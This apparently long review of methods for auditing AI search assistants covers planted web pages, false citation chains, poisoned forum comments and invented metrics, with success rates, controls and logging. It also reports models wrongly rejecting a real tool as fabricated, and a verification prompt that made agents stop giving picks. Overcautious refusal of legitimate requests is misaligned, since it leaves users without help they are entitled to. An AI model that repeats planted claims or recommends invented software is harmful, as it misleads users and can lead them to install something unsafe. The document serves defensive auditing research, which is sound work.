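| Three different types of source that agree | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% |
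| A false authority, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 3 | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Across all six conditions, the success rate ranged from 0.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash (83 of 264 answers). The rate for GPT-5.4-mini was 0.8 percent.

The 31.4 percent figure depends on the researchers' choice of attacks. It gives equal weight to six conditions, three of which rarely worked on most models. If only the last three conditions in the table counted, Gemini 3 Flash's average would be 55 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would score zero under any weighting, but for most other models the overall figure is useful mainly for comparison within this test. Across all models, the success rate of the chain of citations also varied by subject, at 66 percent for answers about consumer technology and 18 percent for those about finance.

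#### Several sources that seem independent

In a further experiment with Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers varied the number of false entries. The success rate was 39 percent with one source, 55 percent with two different sources that agreed, and 77 percent with three. Repeating a single source two or three times made little difference. Those copies also displaced real results, so displacement is unlikely to explain the rise. The model apparently treated different-looking websites as independent sources, although one author could have written all of them.

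The position of the false entries among the ten results had no statistically significant effect. However, with three agreeing sources, the success rate was 77 percent at the top of the list and 64 percent in the middle, and about 44 answers per position are too few to rule out a real difference of that size. Results also varied slightly between runs. The main experiment had a success rate of 73 percent in what appears to be the same condition, with three agreeing sources at the top.

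An audit that plants one page is therefore a different test from an audit that plants three. An auditor who publishes a single page on one site may get a much lower rate than a marketer who can afford several pages.

#### A defensive prompt, and its possible cost

Chen and colleagues also gave three models a defensive prompt based on guidance from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. It contained instructions to rank sources by quality, treat web content as possibly hostile, and find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. The success rate fell from 31.4 to 24.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1 to 12.9 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 17.4 to 6.1 percent for MiniMax M2.7.

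The prompt helped, but it left most of Gemini's problem in place. It made no useful difference against the chain of citations, where Gemini's success rate was 66 percent without the prompt and 68 percent with it. One possible reason is that requiring several independent sources does little good if the model can't distinguish sources that are independent from those that only appear to be.

A low success rate can also hide a tendency to reject things that are real. The researchers checked for this in a smaller test, with ten questions about skills, which are add-ons for AI agents, for the real open-source assistant OpenClaw. With unaltered search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer to any of them, and in eight cases it dismissed OpenClaw or its skills as fabricated or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini did not make this mistake. But when three false sources recommended an invented skill, GPT-5.4-mini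 recommended it all ten times and supplied the command to install it, while Claude refused every time.

Claude's wrongful rejections may be limited to OpenClaw, since it made none on three questions about another agent or on eight about other developer tools. Blanket refusal also doesn't explain its 0.0 percent score in the main test, where the researchers saw it identify suspicious results and answer from the others. But a model that rejected every unfamiliar name would get the same score. An audit can detect this by including questions about real but little-known products and counting wrongful rejections separately.

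### The placement assumption

Chen and colleagues state that they "assume placement success", and their proxy guarantees it. The 31.4 percent is therefore how often Gemini 3 Flash recommended the product after the false content had reached it, not how often someone who published such a page would succeed.

If a search system returns a planted page in 20 percent of searches, and the assistant endorses the page's claim in 30 percent of those, the end-to-end rate is 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6 percent. A controlled test that always includes the page in the search results would measure 30 percent.

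Placement can reverse a comparison between assistants. A second assistant might endorse the claim only 15 percent of the time when it is given the page, but have a search system that returns the page 60 percent of the time. Its end-to-end rate would be 9 percent. It would rank as the safer of the two in the controlled test, although its users would get the false answer more often.

The average endorsement rate must also come from searches in which the page really appeared, because placement and endorsement may rise together. Suppose that half of an audit's topics are obscure and half are well covered. On obscure topics, the search system places the page 38 percent of the time, and the model endorses it in 50 percent of the searches where it appears. On well-covered topics, the figures are 2 percent and 10 percent. Average placement is 20 percent, and a controlled test that forced the page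 into every search would find average endorsement of 30 percent. Multiplying these averages gives an end-to-end rate of 6 percent. The true rate is 9.6 percent, the average of 19 percent on obscure topics and 0.2 percent on well-covered ones.

This matters for SearchGEO because many of its questions are about subjects such as password managers and employment law, where an unknown page faces strong competition. Its two most successful conditions also need three false pages in the results at once. Three pages that each had a 20 percent chance of appearing would all appear in 0.8 percent of searches if their chances were independent, and in 20 percent if they always appeared together. Nobody can work out the live rate from SearchGEO without knowing which case is closer to the truth.

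#### How much placement can vary

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, showed offline that a page's placement depends strongly on the ranking system. They collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions, then gradually added 20 misleading pages written by a language model, until two-thirds of the available pages were misleading. Misleading pages took about 19 percent of the top ten places under BM25, a standard method that ranks pages largely by matching words, compared with less than 0.1 percent under a ranker based on a language model.

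Even when BM25 supplied the misleading pages, they made up only 0.5 percent of the citations from the model that wrote the answers. A test of ranking alone would have found a serious problem that was almost absent from the citations.

Results on the live web also depend on which site hosts the page. When Liu and colleagues published posts on their own WordPress site, no product had cited any of them after a week, even when there were 40. Articles on platforms that the products already cited often did much better. The products may have retrieved some of the WordPress posts without citing them, but the result still suggests that not every page will succeed as Germain's did.

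### User comments as sources

An auditor can measure placement without publishing anything. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), a team at Cornell, did so for a different kind of planted content in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They studied deep research agents, which run many searches on one question and write a long report with citations. They found that these agents often return to the same forum threads and other pages that the public can edit. Someone who adds a comment to such a page doesn't need to get a new page ranked, because the existing one already ranks well.

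The researchers ran 176 questions through three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Their software passed each search to Google and changed the results only if they included a chosen page. In that case, it added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business, such as a Mexican restaurant in Austin, to the snippet that the agent received. Placement therefore depended on Google's real results, whereas SearchGEO guarantees it.

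| Agent | Search returned the page | Report named the invented item, when search returned the page | Report named it, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, apart from rounding. The paper's abstract gives a range of 38 to 51 percent of reports, which matches the middle column, so it excludes runs in which the search never returned the page. Over all runs, the range was 22 to 37 percent. Luo and colleagues repeat the 38 to 51 percent range in their survey, also as a share of reports.

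In a later experiment, the team ran 460 questions about medical supplements through Co-STORM. Search returned the altered page for 21.5 percent of the questions, and Co-STORM's report named a nonexistent compound in 46.5 percent of those cases, or 10 percent overall. When search returned the page, the model was about as susceptible as before, but search returned it less often.

Even these figures depend on favorable placement. For each group of related questions, the researchers chose the public page that the agent had retrieved most often in earlier runs, so a page chosen less carefully would do worse. They also added the words directly to the search snippet, whereas a real comment would have to survive moderation and the search engine would then have to select it for the snippet. To address the selection problem, they added a longer text to the end of complete Reddit threads, on up to three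 pages per group of questions, and Co-STORM named the invented item in 18.8 percent of all runs. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small, now old model, and a newer one might respond to the comments differently.

The experiment didn't test whether such a snippet can manipulate commercial products, because the researchers couldn't intercept the products' searches and considered it unethical to post false comments on the live web. It therefore doesn't support the claim in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that a snippet is often enough to manipulate the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search. The researchers instead recorded which sources the products cited in answer to the same 176 questions. User-generated pages made up 12.1 percent of citations from Gemini Deep Research but only three of 748 from OpenAI Deep Research. This suggests that Gemini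 is more exposed to the technique, but it doesn't show how often a planted comment would change its answers. OpenAI's product may also have read such pages without citing them.

### An offline test of deep research agents

Luo and colleagues found no study that had planted content and traced it into the reports of a commercial deep research product. Their own November 2026 experiment didn't do this either. It ran entirely offline, which let them decide what the right answer was.

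The researchers chose 20 categories of consumer product, such as robot vacuums, and invented five products in each. One was clearly the best, and another, the target, ranked third. A language model wrote 18 honest pages per category consistent with that ranking. The researchers then added three false pages and asked an agent to research the products in three rounds of searches and name a top pick. They completed 3,520 runs with models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families. Without the false pages, the agents picked the best product every time.

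The agents never picked the target when pages simply promoted it as the best overall, even though they read those pages in every run and cited them in every report. Adding an instruction to AI systems raised the rate to only 5 percent. Other pages invented a performance measure and reported that the target scored highest on it. With these, the agents picked the target in 16 percent of runs, although it led on none of the ordinary criteria.

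The failure of plain promotion seems to conflict with SearchGEO, where three agreeing sources often succeeded. The surrounding pages probably explain much of the difference. In Luo and colleagues' collection, honest reviews covered the target and favoured a rival. In SearchGEO, the real search results did not mention the invented product, so none directly contradicted the false sources. The two studies also used different models and agents. Because an endorsement rate depends on the other pages the model receives, a controlled study should describe those pages as carefully as the false ones.

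Luo and colleagues tested the effect of coverage by cutting the honest pages from 18 to six per product type while keeping the same false ones. With the invented measure, the share of runs that picked the target rose from 16 to 28 percent. This comparison, which the Pravda studies could not make, supports the view that data voids make false content more effective. The effect varied by model. The rate rose from 22.5 to 47.5 percent for Qwen and from 2.5 to 7.5 percent for DeepSeek, but stayed at 30 percent for Kimi.

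The experiment provides very little evidence about placement on the real web. Three false pages competed with at most 18 honest ones on the same product, ranked by BM25 instead of a commercial search engine, and the agents read at least one false page in 99 or 100 percent of runs. The small collection therefore guaranteed placement almost as firmly as SearchGEO's proxy did. The researchers present their results as evidence that the technique can work, not as a success rate for real products.

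Their test of defences also shows why every controlled study needs clean runs, with no false pages present. Prompting Qwen and DeepSeek agents to verify claims across sources cut their combined rate of picking the target from 20 to 8.8 percent. But in clean runs, the same prompt cut their rate of picking the best product from 100 to 86 percent, mostly because they stopped naming any top pick. SearchGEO's success rate would not reflect such a drop.

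### Using the settings together

Multiplying a placement rate from a live test by an endorsement rate from a controlled one gives a valid rate for a commercial product only if the pages, questions and software match, and the software seldom does. When Chen and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash inside OpenClaw instead of their own simple agent, the success rate of a single source with false credentials rose from 27 to 59 percent. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, it fell from 23 to 11 percent. Because changing the surrounding software can shift results this much, a model's laboratory score cannot safely represent ChatGPT or the Gemini app.

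An auditor who wants the end-to-end rate for a product therefore has to measure it on the live product, using claims harmless enough to publish. Controlled tests are better for finding out why an assistant endorses a page, and they can show which features are worth including in the more expensive live test. For dangerous subjects, the auditor can use falsehoods already in circulation, though the cause of a bad answer will be less certain.

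Controlled studies are also harder to rerun than they might appear. Chen and colleagues published their code, questions, cleaned-up answers and judgements, so anyone can check the scoring. They share the false pages only with people who agree not to put them on the web, and they don't release raw copies of real search results, which are under copyright. Some follow-up searches went to live Google, whose results change, and companies can withdraw or alter the models. Another team could repeat the test closely today, but an auditor who wants to repeat it in two years should save every search result and record the exact version of every model.

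## Building planted pages and their controls

Auditors cannot control much of the live web, so to measure the effect of a planted page, or of one feature of it, they have to build the comparison into the pages. Researchers who study discrimination in housing and hiring cannot control landlords or employers either, and much of their method applies here.

### Paired testing in housing and hiring

In a paired test, two people pose as applicants who match in every respect that should matter and differ in one trait, such as race or disability. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development relies on such tests in its national studies. For its *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets*, white and minority testers made 4,600 paired visits to real estate and rental agents in 23 metropolitan areas in 2000.

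*Measuring Racial Discrimination* (National Academies, 2004) treats discrimination as a problem of causal inference. Agents may show white applicants more homes because of prejudice, or because applicants differ in income or in what they asked for. Nobody can observe how an agent would have treated the same person with a different skin colour, so in a paired test the second tester stands in for that missing observation. Both testers visit the same agent about the same home, so differences between agents or homes cannot explain unequal treatment. A single pair can still mislead, because someone may rent the home between the two visits. If the order of visits is random, such accidents tend to cancel out over many pairs, and the average difference in treatment estimates the effect of race.

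Live testers also differ in charm, accent and confidence. Researchers studying hiring reduced that problem by sending fictitious written applications that were identical except for a feature such as the applicant's name. But in 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman showed that even applications matched this way can give misleading results.

An application reveals only part of an applicant's ability. Suppose the hidden part has the same average in two groups but varies more in one, and an employer invites applicants who seem likely enough to meet a fixed standard. Applicants from the more variable group then have a better chance of meeting the standard if the applications fall short of it, and a worse chance if the applications exceed it. An employer who holds everyone to one standard can therefore seem to favour either group, depending on how good the researcher made the applications.

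A similar problem arises with web pages, because an assistant uses only a few of the pages its search could return. Two pages with the same text may sit on sites that differ in ways the auditor cannot see, such as how a search engine rates them. Suppose scores for pages on old and new sites are normally distributed with the same average, but with a standard deviation of 1 on old sites and 2 on new ones. If a page must score at least 2 points above the average to be used, 2 percent of pages on old sites and 16 percent on new sites will qualify. If the threshold is 2 points below the average, 98 percent and 84 percent will. Old sites would therefore look worse on a competitive topic, where the threshold is high, and better on an easy one, where it is low.

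The objection about hidden variation matters less for an audit than for a study of prejudice. A court wants to know why an employer treated two people differently, while an auditor may only want to know which pages reach users more often. A fair comparison can show that, but only for topics and pages like the ones tested. To generalize about old sites, an auditor should use topics that range from easy to hard. If the gap keeps the same direction across that range, it is hard to explain by hidden variation alone.

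### A claim that nobody has made

In the live experiment by Guerra and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi, inventing the claims took considerable work. Two of the researchers drafted 90, each a line or two long, about business, health, law, politics and technology. The others checked and voted on them, and after three hour-long meetings the team kept 56.

Some claims failed because they were not new enough. The team wanted to give the outdated medical term "hysteria" a new meaning, but searches returned too much reliable material about it. Other claims could have reached people looking for real information. The team dropped one about an invented aircraft that outperformed its competitors because it might have appeared in searches about actual aircraft.

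An invented name also has to remain intact when the assistant rewrites the query. Liu and colleagues, at Fudan University, published three posts about each of ten invented subjects, and nine subjects produced at least one citation or marker. The tenth, the "Muxi Yige aroma storage box", never appeared in 210 answers. The researchers' inspection suggested that the products had misread the name or changed it. An auditor who had tested only the box might have concluded that all ten products resisted planted content.

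Before publishing, the auditor asks every product in the audit the planned questions and searches the web for the claim and its markers. Liu and colleagues measured prior presence as the share of the ten products that already gave at least one specific factual claim about the subject. They accepted a subject only if this share was below 0.05, which meant that none of the ten products could give such a claim. One subject, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, already had plenty of coverage, so they required only the markers to be absent.

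A few answers that don't repeat the planted claims, like Claude's in the hot-dog test, are weak evidence that a model resists them. Repeating the questions and planting details that a model is unlikely to invent make the results more reliable.

Guerra and colleagues asked ChatGPT about candidate claims while selecting them, but their baseline with the actual questions tested only ChatGPT and covered just 23 of the 56 claims. ChatGPT denied 17 of those claims. It connected the other six to something real, and three of those six answers also contained unsupported statements.

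### Markers that an answer would include

A useful trace marker is hard to guess, absent from the question and natural to repeat. Guerra and colleagues invented a "Prof. Benji Nato", an "AeroColor Safety Study 2025" and the phrase "spectral contrast gain in humid haze" for a false story that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. An answer that cites Professor Nato to explain the red paint almost certainly draws on the page or a copy of it.

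Precise figures work better than round ones. Liu and colleagues wrote that their invented Cactus Gravity Protocol reduces bubble formation inside fuel tanks by 94.7 percent, a figure that a model is unlikely to produce by chance. Their list for the article about programmers includes a weaker phrase, "junior developers", which could appear in any answer on the subject and so can't identify a source by itself.

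In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put unguessable codes on their test pages and asked the assistants to quote them, which proved that the page's text had reached the model. An ordinary user would not ask for a code, and an assistant would have no reason to include one in an answer about aircraft. An audit that simulates ordinary users therefore needs markers that are part of the planted story. It will still miss some answers that draw on the page, because an assistant can repeat the main claim without any of the markers.

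The page's format matters too. In tests by Chen, Canini and colleagues, when a page supplied codes through JavaScript, none of the systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the maker of Grok) returned them. OpenAI's system also rejected files labelled as Markdown, XML, CSV or Word documents, although it had downloaded them. Auditors should therefore put the markers in the visible text of a plain HTML page, preferably near the top. Guerra and colleagues took a similar approach, using self-contained pages of 700 to 1,000 words without JavaScript.

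### A matched page and a coin toss

Two nearly identical web pages are harder to keep separate than two testers in a housing audit, because a landlord can deal with both testers without knowing that they form a pair. Google may treat the pages as duplicates and index only one. If an assistant receives both, it may treat them as two sources that agree, and such agreement raised the success rate in the SearchGEO experiment.

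The auditor can avoid this by inventing two similar claims, such as one about a new spice at a food fair and one about a new tea at a similar fair. Each claim gets one page, with the same template, length, number of markers and publication time, and the auditor asks about both in the same words. The pages differ in the feature under study, such as whether they present the claim as a ranked list.

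A coin toss for each pair then decides which twin gets the feature. Without it, an auditor who expects lists to do well may unknowingly give them to the more promising claims. The risk is considerable because claims vary widely in how often they appear in answers. Guerra and colleagues planted a story that green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi were coordinated political branding, and it appeared in all nine answers on that subject. Another page on the same website, about the return of infrared file transfer between phones, appeared in none.

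If each twin is scored only on whether it appears, only split pairs, in which one page appears and the other doesn't, can show which version does better. If the feature made no difference, each split pair would be equally likely to go either way, so the chance that all *k* of them favoured the predicted version would be (1/2)^*k*. That chance is one in eight with three split pairs, which is weak evidence, and about one in a thousand with ten.

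Some features can't be changed alone. Moving a page from a new site to an old one also changes the site's incoming links, its other content and how often search engines crawl it. An auditor can still compare the two sites fairly, but should attribute the result to the site as a whole, not to its age.

### Claims that stay unpublished

The auditor should also leave a random selection of the finished claims unpublished and ask the assistant about them on the same days as the published ones. These claims are negative controls. Since no page about them exists, any apparent success must come from guessing, a scoring mistake or a leak, for instance through the auditor's own conversations with the assistant.

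Suppose details matching the markers appear in 12 percent of answers about published claims and 2 percent of answers about unpublished ones. The pages then account for about 10 of the 12 percentage points. The prior-presence check cannot replace this comparison because it is done before publication. If a company releases a new model a week after publication and that model guesses more freely, researchers who only compare answers from before and after publication would attribute the extra guesses to the planted pages. Testing unpublished claims would reveal the change, because matches would increase for those claims too.

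Guerra and colleagues did not hold back any claims as controls, and the 34 they dropped would have been poor ones because the team had rejected many of them for specific faults. But 15 of the published pages came close to serving as controls. The researchers put them on new sites without telling any search engine, and none of the 135 answers about them contained planted content. The same questions and scoring rules therefore produced no false positives for pages the assistants had probably never seen.

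### What a server log can show

An auditor who runs the website can read a log of every page request, including the time, the network address and the visiting program's self-reported name. Chen, Canini and colleagues tested how much these logs reveal about what AI search systems do. They ran two websites, queried systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google through their APIs, and tried ten consumer apps.

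They gave each system a page address with a tag identifying the system, so they could trace every request. A planted-page audit can't use such tags, because the assistant has to find the page by searching, and the address in a search index is the same for every assistant. The auditor therefore has to rely on timing and declared names. OpenAI's requests carried the name ChatGPT-User and Anthropic's carried Claude-User, but xAI's looked like they came from ordinary Safari or Chrome browsers on a Mac. xAI's requests came in groups, with a median of six per question, from 7,774 different IP addresses. A log filtered for the names of AI companies would miss all of them. But on a page that nobody else visits, a burst of browser requests seconds after a question to Grok would strongly suggest that Grok had fetched the page.

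The log becomes more useful alongside the answers:

| Request in the log | Marker in the answer | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The assistant fetched the page and used its content |
| Yes | No | The system fetched the page, but the model did not receive the text or did not use it |
| No | Yes | The assistant used a stored copy, a search snippet or another site's copy |
| No | No | The search did not return the page, or the assistant ignored a stored version |

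A request for a page does not prove that the answer used it. When Chen, Canini and colleagues changed a page and OpenAI's system fetched the new version, about 60 percent of its follow-up answers still gave the old content.

An assistant can reuse a page it fetched earlier, so the absence of a new request doesn't show that an answer didn't use the page. After one account asked ChatGPT, Claude or Mistral's Le Chat about a page, a second account got the page's content without any new request in all three runs. Gemini's app reused pages only within the same account, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched them again each time. A log can therefore show that a system fetched a page at least once, but not how many answers used it.

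A stored page error can also disrupt a test. When the researchers repaired a test page that had returned an error, Anthropic's system did not request it again while they watched, for up to about 11 hours. The auditor should make sure the page loads reliably before asking the first question. The site's robots.txt file, which lists what automated visitors may read, should also allow AI systems. Of the three companies' systems, only Anthropic's requested that file.

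For ChatGPT, auditors have a second source of evidence. Guerra and colleagues found that its website sends the user's browser a record of the search queries, the addresses retrieved and the addresses cited. After they reported this, OpenAI removed some internal data but deliberately kept the search record. An auditor can use this record to see whether a planted page achieved placement even when the answer does not mention the page.

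### The data-void experiment

Guerra and colleagues published one page for each of their 56 claims and gave the pages three levels of visibility. Twenty went on a website more than six years old that already had indexed pages and links from other sites. Google indexed this site automatically. Another 21 went on new sites hosted by GitHub, and the team submitted these pages to Google by hand. The last 15 went on similar new sites, but the team did not submit them.

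The team wrote a short question about each claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. On a single day, 25 days after launch, they put all three versions to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro and collected 504 answers. Planted content or a link to it appeared in 156 answers (31 percent). Of these, 144 linked to the page and used its content, five used the content without a link, and seven only listed the page as a source.

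| Assistant | Established site | New site, submitted to Google | New site, not submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 43% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% |
| All three | 56% | 29% | 0% |

The 31 percent figure depends on how many pages the researchers put at each level. Without the 15 pages that never appeared, it would be 42 percent. All five answers that used content without a link came from Gemini, for which the team had no baseline. However, leaving them out would lower the total by only one percentage point.

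The researchers found no significant overall difference between the assistants, but the table shows that the assistants differed by type of site. Gemini repeated or linked to content from the established site twice as often as ChatGPT did, but content from the new sites only a third as often. The statistical model could not reveal this reversal because it estimated one overall effect for each assistant, so the overall result should not reassure anyone choosing a product.

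The experiment also shows that a successful demonstration does not establish how often planted pages appear in answers. The 41 pages on the established site or submitted to Google appeared in only 42 percent of the answers about them, but 33 of the pages appeared in at least one of their nine answers. A journalist who planted one of these pages and asked all nine questions would have had about an 80 percent chance of getting a screenshot of an answer that included it.

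#### Warnings and tone

Of the 149 answers that cited or used planted content, 40 (26.8 percent) included a warning or expressed doubt. The other 109 make up 22 percent of all 504 answers. That 22 percent is a closer measure of endorsement than the 31 percent, although an answer without a warning doesn't always present the claim as true.

Tone made little difference to whether planted content appeared. It did so in 34 percent of answers to excited questions, 31 percent for neutral ones and 28 percent for sceptical ones, and the differences were not statistically significant. Tone had more effect on warnings:

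| Tone | Planted content appeared | Warning, when the answer cited or used it | Cited or used without a warning, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 34% | 25% | 24% |
| Neutral | 31% | 16% | 25% |
| Sceptical | 28% | 41% | 15% |

Sceptical users were therefore less likely to get the planted claim without a warning, but they still did in about one answer in seven. Adding more of the page's vocabulary to the neutral questions raised the share of answers with planted content from 31 to 39 percent. Even the neutral questions contained the invented term or premise, so all these rates describe people who have already heard something about the claim, such as someone who asks about an invented supplement by name rather than asking which supplements are safe.

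Results also varied with the kind of claim. Stories attached to a recent event, such as the red aircraft, appeared in 49 percent of answers, compared with 19 percent for conspiracy theories built into the question, such as governments using 5G towers to push people into rural areas. The researchers suggest that a preference for fresh pages helps stories about recent events and that loaded questions may trigger safeguards, but they did not test either explanation.

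#### Writing style

Before planting any pages, Guerra and colleagues looked for features of writing that might help a page get retrieved. They gave ChatGPT 282 questions from BrowseComp, a set of difficult search tasks, and compared the relevant pages it retrieved with the relevant pages it did not. Accurate technical terms were associated with 2.3 times the odds of retrieval, statistics with 2.1 times the odds, and fluent prose with lower odds.

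The team then wrote 46 planted pages with five promising features: technical terms, statistics, links to sources, an early summary and a section on safety or limitations. They removed all five from the other ten pages. The features made no detectable difference. The published estimates imply that the odds of success were about 0.8 times as high for pages with the features as for pages without them, with a margin of error from 0.5 to 1.4. The true margin is probably wider, because only ten claims lacked the features and answers about the same claim tend to be similar.

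These results need not conflict. The planted pages had very little competition on their subjects, unlike the BrowseComp pages, so the quality of their presentation may have mattered less. Technical terms may also never have helped, and may just be common on sites that search systems favour for other reasons. The BrowseComp comparison cannot separate these explanations, because nobody assigned the features to the pages. The experiment with planted pages could have done so, but it bundled five features together and tested them in a data void. It gives marketers little reason to expect that such writing will help an obscure page, and it doesn't show what would happen on a crowded topic.

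#### Uneven groups and bundled features

The researchers assigned fewer claims to the conditions in which they expected little success. This left more pages for studying other differences but made comparisons with the small groups less precise. They also do not say they assigned claims at random, so stronger claims may have ended up on the established site, which could explain part of the gap between 56 and 29 percent.

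The established site also differed from the new ones in age, links, existing content, host and method of indexing. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. All 20 pages were on a single site, and another old site might have done better or worse.

The comparison between the two groups of new sites is cleaner because both used GitHub's hosting, had no history, and differed mainly in whether the team had submitted the pages to Google. Submitted pages appeared in 29 percent of answers and the others in none. Chance differences between the chosen claims are unlikely to explain that gap, so getting into a search index was probably the decisive step. However, GitHub's hosting gave the researchers no access to crawler logs, so they could not confirm that the assistants had never fetched the unsubmitted pages. A website can also have few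 visitors and still be visible to the assistants, as Germain's was.

### Five matched pairs

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the host more directly. They first asked ten AI search products 120 questions and used the 17,211 resulting citations to identify the sites each product favoured. Baijiahao, a publishing platform owned by the Chinese search company Baidu, supplied 20 percent of the citations in Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, but none of those in the other products.

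The team then chose five little-known travel destinations and wrote two articles about each. The articles in a pair had the same structure, length and timing and similar headings, but different markers. The team posted one article on a platform that the products often cited and the other on a platform that they rarely or never cited. The researchers then asked all ten products five questions about each destination and checked the answers for a link to either article or one of its markers.

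In all five pairs, the article on the favoured platform produced the first signal. If the platforms had been equally good, chance would have produced this result about 3 percent of the time, or (1/2)⁵. The team then added more articles on the less favoured platforms. The most successful of these needed 20 articles before any product showed a sign of them, and no product had cited the researchers' own WordPress site after 40.

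These results suggest a large effect, but the two articles in each pair also took opposing positions on whether the destination was worth visiting. According to the marker lists in Liu and colleagues' appendix, the positive article was on the favoured platform in all five pairs. The paper nevertheless describes the positions as counterbalanced, which would mean that the favoured platform carried the negative article in some pairs. For one destination, the article on the favoured platform mentioned low prices and a photogenic lighthouse, while the other mentioned expensive flights and oil pollution. The effect may therefore be due to the platform, the positive content or both. Positive articles might, for example, better match questions from people planning a trip.

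Both articles about a destination could also appear in the same search results, so the test shows which article won when they competed, not whether the losing article would have gone unnoticed on its own. A signal from any one of ten products was enough to decide a pair, so the five wins do not show that every product shares the preference. Because the researchers added the extra articles later, the platform that needed 20 of them also had more time to be noticed. They therefore warn against using the number as a general exchange rate between platforms.

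Tossing a coin for each destination to decide which platform got the positive article would have removed the systematic link between platform and position. A stronger design would use pairs of twin destinations, with the positive article on the favoured platform for one twin and on the other platform for the second. If the favoured platform still won across a few dozen pairs, the tone of the articles could not explain the result.

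## Simulating users with controlled accounts and prompts

An assistant's answer depends on what the web contains, who asks, which product they use and how they word the question. An auditor therefore has to plan the simulated users as carefully as the planted pages.

### Five kinds of algorithm audit

Before assistants could search the web, researchers were already asking how search engines and recommendation systems treat different people. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, started from the paired tests used in housing and hiring and described five designs for online platforms:

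- Code audit: researchers examine the algorithm itself.
- Noninvasive user audit: users describe their normal use of a platform or share records of it.
- Scraping audit: researchers send a platform repeated requests without posing as ordinary users, as a journalist at *The Atlantic* did to count Netflix's 76,897 micro-genres.
- Sock puppet audit: computer programs pose as users, often through accounts that the researchers have created.
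- Crowdsourced audit: paid workers or volunteers take the place of the programs.

A code audit would reveal little about planted pages, because even a complete copy of an assistant's software would not show which pages it will find on the web next week. Most tests of assistants are scraping audits or sock puppet audits. In a scraping audit, a researcher sends questions to a model through a programming interface. In a sock puppet audit, the researcher runs a script that types into the consumer chatbot from a test account.

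### What sock puppets can isolate

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether people in Leeds and Chicago get different answers about a planted claim. Real residents of the two cities also differ in their past searches and phrasing, which makes the effect of location hard to isolate. The auditor can instead create several accounts with the same settings, randomly assign half to each city, and ask the same question from every account at the same time. Answers will vary even within a city, because a model seldom writes the same answer twice, so the auditor has evidence that location matters only if answers differ more between the cities than within them.

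In an early audit of Google Search, *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), Hannak, Sapiezynski and colleagues studied the search results of 200 real users and estimated that personalisation changed about 12 percent of the results. To look for causes, they created accounts that differed in one feature at a time, such as age, gender or search history. Only being logged in and the location of the IP address made a measurable difference.

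The researchers used real users to measure how much results varied and controlled accounts to identify which features could cause the variation. But their finding about search history comes from artificial histories, and a short scripted history may not have the same effect as years of real use.

Test accounts can also behave in ways that few customers do. Guerra and colleagues questioned ChatGPT from two new free accounts, which were temporarily restricted for sending too many questions. The researchers then slowed down to batches of 40 questions, with the batches an hour apart. An auditor should spread questions over more accounts and more hours, both to look less unusual and to keep one restricted account from halting the test. Company terms may forbid automated accounts altogether.

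Separate accounts, even new ones, are not fully independent, because some assistants reuse a page that they fetched for another account. The auditor can ask the questions in a random order so that the same group of accounts does not always get pages already fetched for another group.

### Which settings to fix and which to vary

Two options for each of the seven settings below would give 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and collecting 100 answers per combination would take 12,800 questions. Fixing all seven settings for the main test and then changing one at a time is more practical.

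| Setting | Main test | Separate comparison | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Logged in, new accounts | Logged out, where the product allows it | Account number and age |
| Tier | Free | Paid | Plan, and the model name displayed with each answer |
| Memory and custom instructions | Off | On, after a scripted history | Screenshots of the settings |
| Chat history | New chat for each question | Same question after related ones | The whole conversation |
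| Location | One city | Another city or country | Location of the IP address, and the account's country |
| Language | That of the planted page | Another language | Language of the prompt, browser and product |
| Search | Automatic | Forced on | Whether a search ran, its queries if visible, and all sources |

Holding a setting fixed limits what a study's results cover. Guerra and colleagues used free ChatGPT accounts to represent ordinary users. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, used paid plans for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Both choices are reasonable, but neither study can show whether paying changes the answers.

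Memory is the hardest setting to choose. If it is on, a planted claim that comes up in Monday's chat may carry over into Tuesday's answer, which would then no longer depend on the web. Guerra and colleagues therefore turned off both saved memories and references to earlier chats. But saved memories can change the searches that ChatGPT runs, so a test without them misses an effect on real users. To measure it, an auditor could use half the accounts to chat about, say, food fairs for a week and the other half to chat about gardening, with memory on for both, and then use each account to ask one question about a planted claim concerning a food fair.

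Guerra and colleagues used ordinary ChatGPT chats with memory off, which kept earlier conversations out of the answers and let them retrieve the record of searches and sources. The more private temporary chats would also have kept earlier conversations out, but the researchers could not retrieve that record from them.

Wang and colleagues checked whether accounts with the same settings get equally good answers. They put 200 questions from a test of social bias to three accounts for each of four systems, three times per account. ChatGPT's accounts scored between 90.7 and 93.9 percent. For the two Claude models and Gemini, accounts on the same system differed by at most 1.2 percentage points. None of these differences was statistically significant, though ChatGPT's came close. This is some reassurance about new accounts on the same network, but the test did not cover accounts with years of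 use.

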